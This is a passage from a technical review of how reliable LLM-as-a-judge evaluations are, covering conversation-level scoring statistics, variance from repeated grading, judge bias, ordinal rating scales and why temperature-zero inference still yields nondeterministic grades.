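Schessl studied 202 conversations between four German-speaking users and commercial assistants. A model judge labeled each reply, for example as manipulative or not. Schessl tested whether these labels were correlated with numerical measures of the text, such as how much the meaning changed from one turn to the next. When the tests treated all 11,639 turns as independent, 65 of 113 correlations were significant. Schessl then resampled whole conversations with replacement 2,000 times, recalculating each correlation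 to see how much it depended on which conversations were in the sample. Of the 65 correlations, 30 (46.2%) were no longer significant. That share fell to 36.1% when Schessl handled the first turns of each conversation differently.

The correlations that dropped out aren't necessarily false, because the stricter test also misses some real ones. Schessl describes the share that dropped out as a disagreement between two procedures. One user supplied 79.1% of the turns, and on three public collections of human dialogue the share was 0%, 0% and 5.3%. The share therefore doesn't estimate how many evaluation results are wrong. The study also tested correlations, not average scores.

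In one of Schessl's examples, most of the correlation between a measure and the "manipulative" label came from differences between conversations. The correlation was 0.186 over all turns but 0.024 after Schessl subtracted each conversation's own averages. In simulations with no real correlation, the test that treats turns as independent still reported one in up to 70.6% of cases, although its intended error rate was 5%.

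### The minimum

Random errors partly cancel in a mean, but the minimum tends to come from a reply the judge scored too low. Suppose five replies all deserve 8, and the judge's errors are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each reply has an 84% chance of scoring above 7, so the chance that all five do is 0.84⁵, or 42%. The lowest score is therefore below 7 in 58% of cases, and it averages about 6.8.

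The effect grows with the number of turns, as the table shows for conversations in which every reply deserves a score of 8. The last column applies a separate rule, described below, under which every reply must pass.

| Turns | Average mean score | Standard deviation of the mean | Average minimum score | Faultless conversations that fail (5% false alarms per reply) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
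| 2 | 8.0 | 0.71 | 7.4 | 10% |
| 5 | 8.0 | 0.45 | 6.8 | 23% |
| 10 | 8.0 | 0.32 | 6.5 | 40% |
| 20 | 8.0 | 0.22 | 6.1 | 64% |

A ten-turn conversation would need replies that deserve about 8.4 to get the same minimum score, on average, as a five-turn conversation whose replies deserve 8. Comparing minimum scores between conversations of different lengths is therefore unfair to the longer ones, even if the judge is unbiased on every reply.

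Correlated errors reduce the effect, because the part of the error common to the whole conversation moves all the scores together. With a correlation of 0.3 between the errors, the average drop over five replies is 1.16 × √0.7 = 0.97 points instead of 1.16.

The drop also depends on how close the replies are in quality. In dinner conversation A, the walnut cake reply deserves a 2 and the next-worst an 8, so the walnut cake reply nearly always scores lowest and the average minimum stays at about 2. In B, all five replies deserve a 7, and the average minimum falls to 5.8. Judge noise therefore narrows the gap in minimum scores between a consistently competent conversation and one with a serious fault.

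Grading each reply several times helps if each reply's grades are averaged before the minimum is taken. With four independent gradings per reply, the standard deviation of each reply's average is 0.5, and the minimum of those averages is about 7.4 for the five replies that deserve 8. Taking the minimum in each round of grading and then averaging the four minimums still gives 6.8.

HealthBench's worst-of-k measure has the same property. If the judge is noisy, a larger k lowers the score even for a model whose answers are equally good every time.

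### When every reply must pass

Suppose a judge wrongly fails 5% of good replies, its errors are independent, and a conversation passes only if every reply passes. A faultless ten-turn conversation then passes with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so about 40% of such conversations fail. The judge would have to wrongly fail only about one good reply in 200 to keep the share of faultless conversations that fail at 5%. If the errors tend to occur in the same conversations, fewer conversations fail, but never less than 5%.

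Long conversations also contain more opportunities for real mistakes, and a rule that requires every reply to pass should count those. But the failure rate alone doesn't separate real mistakes from false alarms. Suppose 100 of 1,000 ten-turn conversations contain exactly one faulty reply, and the judge detects such faults 80% of the time. About 87 of the 100 faulty conversations fail, some of them because of a false alarm on another reply. About 361 of the 900 faultless ones also fail, so fewer than one in five failed conversations contains a fault.

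Reporting the share of *replies* that pass avoids the length problem. With the same judge, faultless conversations average 95% whether they have two turns or twenty.

Möltner, Tımbıl and Jünger (2015), in *The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components*, studied a medical course at Heidelberg University in which students had to pass two written exams and a practical one. Each exam had a reliability above 0.75, but the estimated kappa between the overall pass/fail decisions and those that error-free scores would have produced was only 0.49. Only 7 of the 147 students failed, and when failures are that rare, a few wrong decisions lower kappa considerably.

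Grading each failed reply a second time can reduce false alarms. If a reply fails only when two independent gradings both fail it, the false-alarm rate drops from 5% to 0.25% per reply, or about 2.5% per ten-turn conversation. However, the detection rate for real faults also falls, from 80% to 64%. If the judge misreads a reply the same way both times, the second grading changes neither rate.

Giving credit if any reply meets a criterion has the opposite effect, since each extra turn is another chance to pass by mistake. *DistressBench* (2026), a test of how models support people in crisis, normally grades only the final reply. When it instead gave credit for any turn, an additional 13.5% of criteria counted as met, and agreement with clinicians fell from a kappa of 0.810 to 0.612. The lower agreement doesn't show that the any-turn rule is wrong, because the clinicians had instructions to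 grade the final reply, and some of the additional criteria may really have been met earlier.

Early endings cause a different problem, because the turns that never happened have no scores. *CoMPASS* (2026), which measures whether models encourage users to treat them as companions, allows up to 12 turns and averages only the ones that occurred. Filling in the missing turns widened the gap between models from a factor of 7.1 to 9.5 under one scheme and 9.2 under another. One model's conversations had mostly ended in refusals, while another's had mostly ended when the simulated user achieved its aim, so the filled-in turns pushed their averages further apart.

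### What repetition can reduce

Evaluators can repeat three different things: they can add scenarios, generate several conversations from the same scenario, or have the judge grade the same conversation several times. Generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, splits the variance of a score into parts to show what each kind of repetition achieves. For n scenarios, m conversations per scenario and k judge calls per conversation,

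variance of the benchmark's mean = S/n + G/(nm) + J/(nmk)

S is the variance between scenarios, G is the variance between conversations generated from the same scenario, and J is the variance between judge calls on the same conversation. The formula assumes that these three contributions are independent and additive, and that the scenarios are a random sample from a larger pool.

Increasing k shrinks only the last term, while increasing n shrinks all three. The bias b doesn't appear because it is the same in every call, and averaging more calls doesn't reduce it.

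Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, estimated similar components for MT-Bench, using the average score of each two-turn conversation. For Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, S was 1.530, G was 0.266 and the remainder was 1.486. That remainder, 45% of the total, includes judges' reactions to particular conversations, which further calls to the same judge wouldn't average out. Using all of it as J therefore makes repeated grading look better than it is. (On single questions, Yagubyan attributed a similar share of the variance, 44.7%, to judge noise.)

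Suppose that generating a conversation costs 4 units and grading it costs 1, that the budget is 480 units, and that every conversation comes from a new scenario:

| Judge calls per conversation | Conversations | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 96 | 0.185 |
| 2 | 80 | 0.178 |
| 4 | 60 | 0.190 |
| 10 | 34 | 0.239 |

Two judge calls per conversation are slightly better than one, and ten are clearly worse. In general, the best number of calls is about √(c × J/(S + G)), where c is the cost of a conversation relative to a judge call. The best number here is 1.8. If the conversations already exist, as in a company's logs, c is zero and the budget is best spent on grading each new conversation once. If doctors have to write each scenario and c is 100, the best number is about nine.

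Zhu and colleagues also prove that, for a fixed number of conversations, using a new scenario for each is at least as good as regenerating conversations from old scenarios.

The standard errors in the table don't include the judge's bias. In Zhu and colleagues' data, five judges gave Qwen 2.5 7B average scores between 5.99 and 8.39, so the choice of judge can change the score by 2.4 points, more than ten times the standard error in any row.

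The biases also differ between the models being graded, so they can change the ranking. Qwen ranked itself joint first among five models, while the average of all five judges ranked it last. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, found a similar preference in GPT-4's MT-Bench comparisons. They estimate that GPT-4's bias toward models from its own developer would raise such a model's chance of winning an otherwise even match from 50% to 60%, but they give no margin of error.

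When Zhu and colleagues used a single randomly chosen judge, the top model differed from the five-judge panel's choice about half the time, whether the judge graded 5 or 50 conversations per scenario. Rotating the five judges, with the same total number of calls, reduced the disagreement to 20% at 5 calls per scenario and 0.2% at 50. Rotation cancels the average differences between the judges but not a bias that all five share.

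*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) uses a simulation to show how such a shared bias can go unnoticed. Three artificial judges scored 120 written requests using four wordings of the same instructions. Kishore calculated a generalizability coefficient, the share of variance that reflects consistent differences between the requests rather than error. It was 0.74 for one call and only 0.78 for five calls with the same judge and wording. Four calls spread over two judges and two wordings gave 0.88. But Kishore had also built all three judges to prefer longer requests, and the coefficient counted the effect of this preference as a consistent difference between the requests. Only a comparison with simulated human scores revealed the bias.

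Lowering the temperature also reduces random variation, but Miller advises against it because it can replace noise with bias. Miller's example is a model answering true-or-false questions, and the same arithmetic applies to a judge. Suppose that at temperature 1 the judge passes each reply with some probability, and that these probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1. On average it passes 67% of replies. If the judge instead always gives the more probable verdict, it passes every reply whose probability was above one half, and the pass rate rises to 75%.

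### Whether 1-to-10 scores can be averaged

All these calculations treat the step from 2 to 3 as equal to the step from 8 to 9. But a judge's scores may indicate only an order. If so, a sound conclusion should still hold when we replace the numbers with any others in the same order.

The mean fails this test for the dinner conversations. A's four good replies add up to 35, the same as B's five replies, so A wins only if its reply about the walnut cake is worth more than 0. If a dangerous reply is worth −5 and the other grades keep their values, A's mean falls to 6 and B wins, although the order of the grades is the same. The minimum and the share of replies that pass still give the same winners, because they depend only on the order of the grades and the position of the pass mark.

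*Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* (Liddell and Kruschke, 2018) shows that treating ordered ratings as quantities can produce false differences, hide real ones and even reverse which group scores higher. It also shows that averaging several ratings doesn't solve the problem. Other statisticians defend the practice because common tests usually give sound results with such ratings in simulations. Zhu and colleagues accept it as an approximation when scores occupy a small part of the scale. The approximation is less reliable near the ends, which is a concern for MT-Bench because good models now score close to the maximum of 10.

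There is some evidence that judges don't use number scales evenly. *Rating the Raters* (2026) fitted a statistical model to ratings by language models and found that the steps between grades were sometimes out of order. In such a model, that means some middle grade is never the most likely one, whatever the quality of the text. The steps were out of order even on questions where the judges agreed well.

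The choice of scale also affects the scores. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, had GPT-5-mini grade identical replies on 13 scales and converted the results to a range of 0 to 100. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, the average grade was 97.4 with a 0-to-5 scale and 93.3 with a 0-to-10 scale. On tasks that call for judgment, such as writing, an average of 19.9% of individual grades on the other twelve scales differed by more than 10 points from the grade on the 0-to-5 scale, compared with 11.8% on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

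One option is to replace the mean with a model of ordered grades, such as the one Katoch and colleagues use, which estimates the distance between neighboring grades, each judge's strictness and each question's difficulty. A simpler option is to check whether the mean is safe to use by comparing two sets of ratings at every possible cutoff, as Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues (2022) recommend in *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items*. If one set has at least as large a share of ratings at or above every cutoff, and a larger share at one or more, it has the higher mean under any numbering that keeps the grades in order. The dinner conversations fail this check because A has more replies scoring at least 8, but B has more scoring at least 7.

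## Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same output

For each possible next token i, the model computes a number a_i, called a logit. At temperature zero, it picks the token with the largest logit instead of drawing one at random, so two gradings match only if the same token has the largest logit at every step of both. On most servers, the logits differ very slightly between runs because the hardware adds the same numbers in a different order.

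### Addition depends on the order

Language models store numbers in floating point, a format that keeps a fixed number of significant digits, so the hardware has to round its results. In BF16, a common 16-bit format, the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give an example with three numbers whose exact sum is 1.0043:

```
(0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1 = 1.0078
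(0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027 = 1
```

In the first line, the two small numbers add up to just over half a step, so the total rounds up. In the second, each is too small on its own to change the total from 1. FP32, a 32-bit format, gives the same result in both orders here, but not for every set of numbers.

Longer sums can give many different results depending on the order of addition. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Horace He added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, although the exact total is zero. Each logit comes from a long series of sums, many with thousands of terms.

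### Other people's requests change the order

Language models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), which divide the work among many cores. The cores can finish in an unpredictable order, and some routines add their results as they arrive, but a model usually needs none of these routines to generate text. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gives exactly the same result every time. Thinking Machines Lab argues that the order of arrival, a common explanation for the variation, is mostly not the cause.

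The order of the additions changes because a server processes several users' requests together, in a batch. If the batch is large, each core can compute whole sums. If it is small, some cores would be idle, so a fast routine splits each sum among several cores and adds the partial sums at the end. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the server, which the user can't see or control. If the user sends the same request twice, the server can therefore group the additions differently.

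A routine is batch-invariant if its result for one request doesn't depend on the batch size. Most fast routines aren't. The server as a whole can still be deterministic, in that exactly the same set of requests would produce the same replies, but no single user controls the whole set.

Long transcripts can also vary because servers often read a long input in pieces, and the boundaries can depend on other requests. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* describes a case from SGLang, an open-source program for running language models. Two users each send 6,000 tokens, and the server reads up to 8,192 tokens at a time. It reads all of the first request and 2,192 tokens of the second, then the rest of the second. The length of the first user's text therefore determines where the server cuts the second user's text, which affects how it groups the additions.

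Servers also save results from text they have already processed, such as grading instructions repeated in every call. The order in which a server adds numbers can depend on how much of the input it has saved results for, unless its routines are designed to prevent this.

### From a rounding difference to a different grade

Between 16 and 32, neighboring BF16 numbers are 0.125 apart. Suppose a judge has finished its explanation and the only plausible ratings are "8", with a logit of 20.125, and "7", with a logit of 20. Their probabilities are 53% and 47%, and at temperature zero the judge writes "8". In a second grading, the additions happen in a different order, so the logit for "8" rounds down to 20 and the logit for "7" rounds up to 20.125. The judge now writes "7", although neither grading involved a random draw.

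Yuan and colleagues recorded a real case of this kind, although the tokens were ordinary words. In one run the probabilities were 49.75% for "know" and 43.91% for "have". In another they were 46.64% and 46.65%, so the model wrote "have". The ratio of the first two probabilities is 1.133, or e^0.125, which corresponds to a difference of one BF16 step for logits between 16 and 32, so the two runs may have differed by a single rounding step.

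In the invented dinner conversation B, all five replies scored 7. If one score dropped to 6, the mean would fall by 0.2 points and the minimum by 1 point.

A developer who can see the token probabilities can reduce this problem by recording the average of the possible ratings, weighted by probability. In the example with "7" and "8", the result would be 7.53 in the first grading and 7.47 in the second, instead of 8 and 7. This helps only with the choice of rating, because a change in the explanation that precedes it can shift the probabilities by much more.

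Most tokens are very unlikely to change between runs. Often only one token is plausible, for example in the middle of a word. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured token probabilities in four open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, running exam questions 50 times alongside other questions on four types of GPU. About 90% of the probabilities varied by less than 0.01%, while roughly 1% varied by as much as 5%. The results were similar across models and GPUs.

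The formula for turning logits into probabilities explains the pattern. With two possible tokens, a small change δ in the difference between their logits changes the first token's probability p by about p(1 − p)δ. For δ = 0.1, p changes by about 2.5 percentage points if it starts at 50%, but by only about 0.1 percentage points if it starts at 99%.

At temperature zero, even a shift of several percentage points in a token's probability changes the output only if the top two tokens are nearly tied. The judge would still choose a rating with a probability of 80%. At higher temperatures, a shift in any moderate probability changes how often the judge writes that token, so rounding differences add to the intended randomness.

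### A longer explanation has more places to diverge

Once one token differs, the judge bases everything it writes afterwards on a different text. Thinking Machines Lab showed this by sending "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts of 1,000 tokens each, and the most common appeared 78 times. All the texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token they split, with 992 giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With batch-invariant routines, all 1,000 texts were identical.

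This was a single question and not a grading task, so the 80 texts don't show how often a judge would change its verdict. Both descriptions of the birthplace are correct, and two explanations that differ only in this way could easily end with the same grade.

The risk that two runs produce different text grows with the length of the judge's output. Suppose, for illustration, that each token has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of changing between runs. The text would then differ in 0.01% of cases if the judge writes only a one-token rating, 2% if it first writes a 200-token explanation, and 39% if it first reasons for 5,000 tokens.

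In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, models that reason at length before answering varied the most. The study, *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (NeurIPS 2025), tested four models at temperature zero on mathematics and programming problems. It used 12 set-ups, combining two types of GPU, GPU counts of two or four, and batch sizes of 8, 16 or 32. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the set-ups, in percentage points, for two of the tests. The first two models listed are the ones that reason at length.

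| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The largest figure, which the paper's abstract calls "up to 9% variation", is a standard deviation of 9.15 across 12 results. The best and worst set-ups must therefore be at least 17 points apart, not 9. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so a single changed answer moves the accuracy by 3.3 points.

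The average score on MATH500, which has 500 problems, varied much less. With BF16, the text of over 90% of the first model's MATH500 answers still differed at some point between set-ups, compared with 2.2% for FP32, but changes in individual answers largely cancel in an average over 500 problems. Likewise, a judge's average over a large benchmark can be stable even when its verdicts on individual conversations change, which is a problem for anyone who uses those verdicts to find faulty conversations.

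There is no simple advice on batch size. Yuan and colleagues found that smaller batches tended to produce more variation in token probabilities, while Fu and colleagues found that larger batches did. The experiments aren't directly comparable, because Yuan and colleagues used two or four GPUs at a time and Fu and colleagues used one.

### Models on other companies' servers

*Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil, Aykent and colleagues, 2024) tested five models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, through online services, where the provider controls the hardware. These models are now old. Each answered eight sets of multiple-choice questions ten times, at temperature zero with a fixed seed. On some sets, accuracy was up to 15 percentage points higher in the best run than in the worst.

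The same paper reports a gap of up to 70 points between "best possible" and "worst possible" performance, but no two runs differed by that much. "Best possible" counts a question as correct if any of the ten runs got it right, and "worst possible" counts it only if all ten did.

Stability depended heavily on the task. With a few worked examples in its prompt, GPT-4o chose the same answer in all ten runs for 99.6% of questions about whether a set of directions leads back to the start. For college mathematics the figure was 50%, and the full text of its response was never identical across all ten runs. Longer answers were generally less stable, in line with the calculation above. But each set had only 100 to 282 questions, and some differences may come from how the program that extracted the answers applied its many fixed rules.

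When Atil and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B on their own GPUs without the usual techniques for speeding up a server, the results were deterministic. This fits the batching explanation, although the researchers couldn't inspect the commercial servers to confirm it.

### Deterministic serving

A developer who runs an open model as a judge can use batch-invariant routines, but they are slower. In Thinking Machines Lab's test with Qwen3-8B on one GPU, generating 1,000 short texts took 26 seconds normally and 55 seconds with the first deterministic version. An improved routine reduced that to 42 seconds, still 62% longer than normal.

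LMSYS added a deterministic mode to SGLang in September 2025 and measured an average slowdown of 34% with its two faster sets of routines. In a test with prompts of different lengths taken from the same long text, normal mode produced as many as 18 different outputs in 50 trials, while deterministic mode produced one. At launch the mode didn't support mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token and include many of the largest open models. LMSYS recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

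vLLM, another open-source program for running models, also has a deterministic mode. As of November 2026 it was still in beta, according to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*. It once required NVIDIA's H100 or newer GPUs but now also supports older NVIDIA models and some AMD and Intel hardware. The developers have tested it on models that include DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and they warn that it may be slower than normal mode.

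A developer should still test the mode on the actual judge and hardware. In *Batch-invariance*, a university seminar report, Yang, In and Zhang (2025) found that the outputs of every small model they tried still varied under vLLM's first version of the mode. They didn't try Qwen3-8B, the model vLLM's developers had used, and the software has changed since.

Batch invariance also doesn't guarantee the same result on a different type of GPU. The software chooses different routines for different GPUs, and the chips' specialized circuits for multiplying matrices round differently (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026, *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*).

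More precise arithmetic makes such differences smaller, but running a model entirely in FP32 takes twice the memory and time of BF16. Yuan and colleagues' method, LayerCast, stores the model in BF16 but calculates in FP32. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged in their tests.

LayerCast makes a changed token unlikely but does not make the calculations identical. Cooper and colleagues tested its method on seven matrix multiplications, and none gave exactly the same result on all three types of GPU. Their own routines, which fix the order of additions in advance, gave identical results for all seven and ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast. These routines cover most of a model's calculations, but not the attention step, in which the model combines information from different parts of the text.

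Repeating the grading is an alternative that doesn't require control of the server. Yuan and colleagues recommend averaging several runs at a temperature above zero and reporting error bars, if there is enough computing power. For the reasoning model with the standard deviation of 9.15 points, the standard deviation across set-ups was 1.7 points for the average of 16 sampled runs and 0.4 for the average of 64. The comparison with 9.15 is approximate, because the sampled runs covered six set-ups instead of 12.

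### Seeds, defaults and model updates

Many services accept a seed, a number that determines the sequence of random draws. At temperature zero there are no draws, so a seed has no effect, and rounding differences can still change the output. At higher temperatures, the same draw can select a different token if the probabilities have changed. Suppose "8" covers draws from 0 to 0.53 in one grading and from 0 to 0.47 in the next, and "7" covers the rest. A draw of 0.50 gives 8 the first time and 7 the second. SGLang's deterministic mode also keeps the probabilities the same, so a request with the same seed gives the same text even at a temperature above zero.

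Some software changes the input without notifying the user. For example, the standard template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date into the model's instructions. When Cooper and colleagues' tests ran past midnight, up to 37.6% of prompts appeared to give different results on different GPUs, but the change of date caused the differences. A judge with such a template receives different text each day, even if the conversation and the grading instructions stay the same.

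If a request doesn't specify a temperature, the service chooses one. In a sample reply from GPT-5 in Microsoft's documentation, the temperature is 1.0, although the request doesn't set it. The default amount of reasoning can also differ between models. It is "medium" for Claude Opus 5.5 and "high" for Claude Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*. A developer who switches between them by changing only the judge's model name therefore also changes how much the judge reasons, without getting an error message.

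Providers can also update a model without changing its name. Between March and June 2023, GPT-4's accuracy at distinguishing prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, according to research cited in *PromptResponse* (2026). Using a dated version, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, protects against this kind of change, but the hardware and batch size can still vary.

### Models that no longer accept a temperature

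For many current models, the caller can't set the temperature to zero. Anthropic instructs developers to omit temperature and two related settings from requests to Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, and some values return an error. Griptape, a third-party programming library, treats every Claude Opus release from 4.7 onward as not accepting a temperature. Callers also can't turn off reasoning on Fable 5.2, and the model determines how long it reasons. A judge based on Fable 5.2 therefore uses sampling that the caller can't switch off, and it generates a long text in which runs can differ.

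According to *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, GPT-5.2 accepts a temperature only if the caller sets its reasoning effort to "none". At any other effort, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return an error if the caller sets a temperature. The same restriction applies to requests for token probabilities, which a developer would need for the weighted average described earlier.

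OpenAI's guide to GPT-6 lists "none" as a reasoning effort for GPT-6.1 Terra but not for GPT-6.1 Sol, whose lowest is "low". If the earlier rule still applies, Terra can grade at temperature zero only without reasoning, and Sol can't grade at temperature zero at all. According to the reseller EvoLink, GPT-6 Astra doesn't support "none" either. Another reseller, APIYI, tells customers to remove the temperature from chat requests to Astra.

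OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models, ignores a temperature sent to Claude Sonnet 5 and returns no error to alert the developer. A researcher could therefore set the temperature to zero in the code and report it in good faith, although the judge never used it.

Some researchers repeat the test instead. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) used GPT-5, which doesn't let users set the temperature, to write tests for software requirements. All three runs had a success rate of about 96%, but the number of valid tests was the same in every run for only 33 of the 43 requirements.

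### What "temperature 0" in a methods section means

Running a judge at temperature 0 means requesting the most probable token at every step. Reporting this setting doesn't show that a second grading would give the same score. If the judge applied the setting, each score comes from a single attempt to choose the most probable tokens, so it doesn't show how much the judge's scores would vary with sampling.

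To reproduce scores from a judge that researchers run themselves, a reader also needs to know the exact model version, the complete input (including anything the template adds), the numerical format, the type and number of GPUs, the software version and whether the routines were batch-invariant.

When the judge model runs on a company's servers, researchers can report the dated model name, the reasoning effort and the complete input, and check that the service accepts the temperature they set. They usually don't know the hardware or the batch size, so they can't report them. To find out how much the remaining variation matters, they have to grade the same transcripts more than once and report how often the verdicts change.

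## Experiments that grade the same text again

Researchers can measure repeatability directly by saving a set of replies and running the judge on them several times. The replies don't change, so any difference in the scores comes from the judge or from the servers that run it. Most of these experiments use single replies, essays or question-answer pairs. The experiments that use conversations mostly use the two-turn ones from MT-Bench.

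### A safety test that left the temperature unset

Tamba studied aisev, an open-source program from Japan's AI Safety Institute for testing the safety of language models. A judge marks each reply as a pass or a fail. The program's requests to the judge did not set a temperature or seed, so the provider used its default temperature of 1.0. When Tamba graded the same items 20 times, some borderline ones switched between pass and fail, with disagreement on an item reaching about 50%. A developer who runs the test once cannot tell which verdicts might change if it were run again.

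Tamba then compared five sampling settings on models from two providers. Setting the temperature to 0 made flips rarer but did not eliminate them. The strictest setting, top_k = 1, eliminates random sampling by keeping only the most probable token. One or two of seven borderline items still received different verdicts in different runs, presumably because of the rounding differences described in the previous section. Because the items were borderline, this rate can't be applied to the whole test. Tamba recommends that evaluation programs report, alongside the scores, how often the judge's verdicts change between runs.

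### Fifty gradings of each comparison

Yagubyan measured how often pairwise verdicts change on 29 tasks in ten categories, such as writing, coding and ethics. Each task had one answer from GPT-4o-mini and one from GPT-4o. Two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared the answers 50 times at temperature 1. The flip rate here is the share of verdicts that differ from the most common one. The judges also gave each answer 50 separate ratings from 1 to 10.

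| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean flip rate, temperature 1 | 13.3% | 13.9% |
| Median flip rate | 4% | 6% |
| Highest flip rate | 46% | 56% |
| Tasks with 50 identical verdicts | 8 of 29 | 10 of 29 |
| Mean flip rate, temperature 0 | 2.8% | 7.9% |

The mean flip rate over both judges was 13.6%, but the medians were much lower because a minority of tasks caused most of the flips. Each judge had eight tasks with a flip rate above 20%. A rate can exceed 50% because a tie is a third possible verdict. At a flip rate of 56%, the most common verdict received 22 of the 50 votes.

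Yagubyan deliberately chose answers of similar quality, which averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, so comparisons between a strong model and a weak one would probably have lower flip rates. The two answers appeared in random order in each trial, so the flip rates reflect both order effects and sampling noise.

At temperature 0, GPT-4.1-mini still gave inconsistent verdicts on 7 of the 29 tasks, and one task had a flip rate of 50%. This test had only ten trials per task, which makes flip rates slightly lower on average. If two verdicts are equally likely, the expected flip rate is 38% with ten trials and 44% with 50. This effect is far too small to explain the drop from 13.3% to 2.8%.

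The separate ratings also varied when repeated on the same task, with a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, so a single rating has a 95% margin of error of about ±1.2. The average gap between the two answers' mean ratings was only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. A single rating of 8 for one answer and 9 for the other is weak evidence that the second is better.

### How many votes a majority needs

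In majority voting, the evaluator runs the judge several times and keeps the most common verdict. Yagubyan drew smaller samples from the 50 verdicts and checked how often their majority matched the majority of all 50. A single verdict matched the full majority 86.6% of the time. Agreement reached 90% with about three verdicts and 95% with 11.

These are averages over very different tasks. On the 14 most stable tasks, three votes were enough for 95%. On the other 15 tasks, reaching 90% took 15 votes, and even 50 votes were not enough for 95%.

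The table gives the number of votes needed for a 95% chance that the majority matches the judge's more common verdict, assuming that the judge has only two possible verdicts and that each grading is independent.

| Probability of the more common verdict | Votes needed |
| --- | --- |
| 90% | 3 |
| 80% | 7 |
| 70% | 15 |
| 60% | about 65 |
| 55% | about 270 |

Voting takes few gradings when the judge is fairly consistent and a great many when it picks each answer about half the time. Running 270 gradings to find out that a judge picks one answer 55% of the time makes little sense. Reporting the comparison as too close to call would be more informative.

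Yagubyan suggests grading everything five to ten times, then running 20 to 50 gradings of the comparisons that remain unclear. The first round catches most of the difficult cases. For example, if the judge's verdicts split 60 to 40 in the long run, five gradings all agree only about 9% of the time.

A majority vote identifies the judge's usual verdict, which can still be wrong. Yagubyan's two judges agreed on 22 of 29 tasks when each verdict was the majority of 50 votes, which gives the kappa of 0.51 mentioned earlier. More votes would therefore barely reduce their disagreement.

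### Temperature affects consistency more than agreement with people

*The Necessity of Setting Temperature in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Sleem and colleagues, 2026) tested six temperatures from 0.01 to 3.0, with ten runs at each. The main judges were two open models, Qwen3-Next-80B and Gemma-3-27B. The test set had 350 items from MT-Bench with human verdicts and 150 from MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. GPT-5.4 supplied the reference verdicts for the exam questions, so agreement with people can be measured only on the MT-Bench items. The judge's instructions describe replies to a single question and don't mention a conversation.

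Consistency here is the share of consecutive runs that gave the same verdict, and agreement is the share of verdicts that matched the human one. The table covers the four MT-Bench set-ups in which nearly every verdict was readable at all three temperatures. In all four, the judge gave its verdict without an explanation. Where it rated the two replies separately, the reply with the higher rating won.

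| Judge and format | Consistency at 0.01 / 1.0 / 3.0 | Human agreement at 0.01 / 1.0 / 3.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma, pairwise | 1.00 / 0.99 / 0.93 | 0.59 / 0.59 / 0.58 |
| Gemma, pairwise with reference answer | 1.00 / 0.98 / 0.88 | 0.57 / 0.57 / 0.56 |
| Gemma, separate ratings | 0.98 / 0.87 / 0.74 | 0.51 / 0.50 / 0.49 |
| Qwen, separate ratings | 0.95 / 0.87 / 0.76 | 0.54 / 0.54 / 0.52 |

Raising the temperature from 0.01 to 3.0 lowered the consistency of Gemma's separate ratings by 24 percentage points but their agreement by only two. Separate ratings were probably less consistent than pairwise verdicts because a one-point change in either rating can create or break a tie.

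Consistency can fall much more than agreement with humans because a changed verdict sometimes matches the human one when the original didn't. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of replies and has two possible verdicts. At a temperature near zero, it always gives the same verdict on a given pair, and that verdict matches the human one on 55 pairs. At a higher temperature, it gives that verdict 70% of the time and the other one 30% of the time. The expected number of matches with the human verdicts is then 55 × 0.7 + 45 × 0.3 = 52, a drop of three points. But two gradings of the same pair now match only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, down from 100%.

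Li and colleagues also estimated that temperatures of 1.5 or more reduced agreement by an average of about 1 to 3 percentage points, and consistency by 10 to 17, compared with lower temperatures.

Asking for an explanation before the verdict made the judges less consistent. At temperature 1, it lowered Qwen's consistency on pairwise comparisons from 0.96 to 0.90 and Gemma's from 0.99 to 0.96. It also did not improve the judges' agreement with people in these tests.

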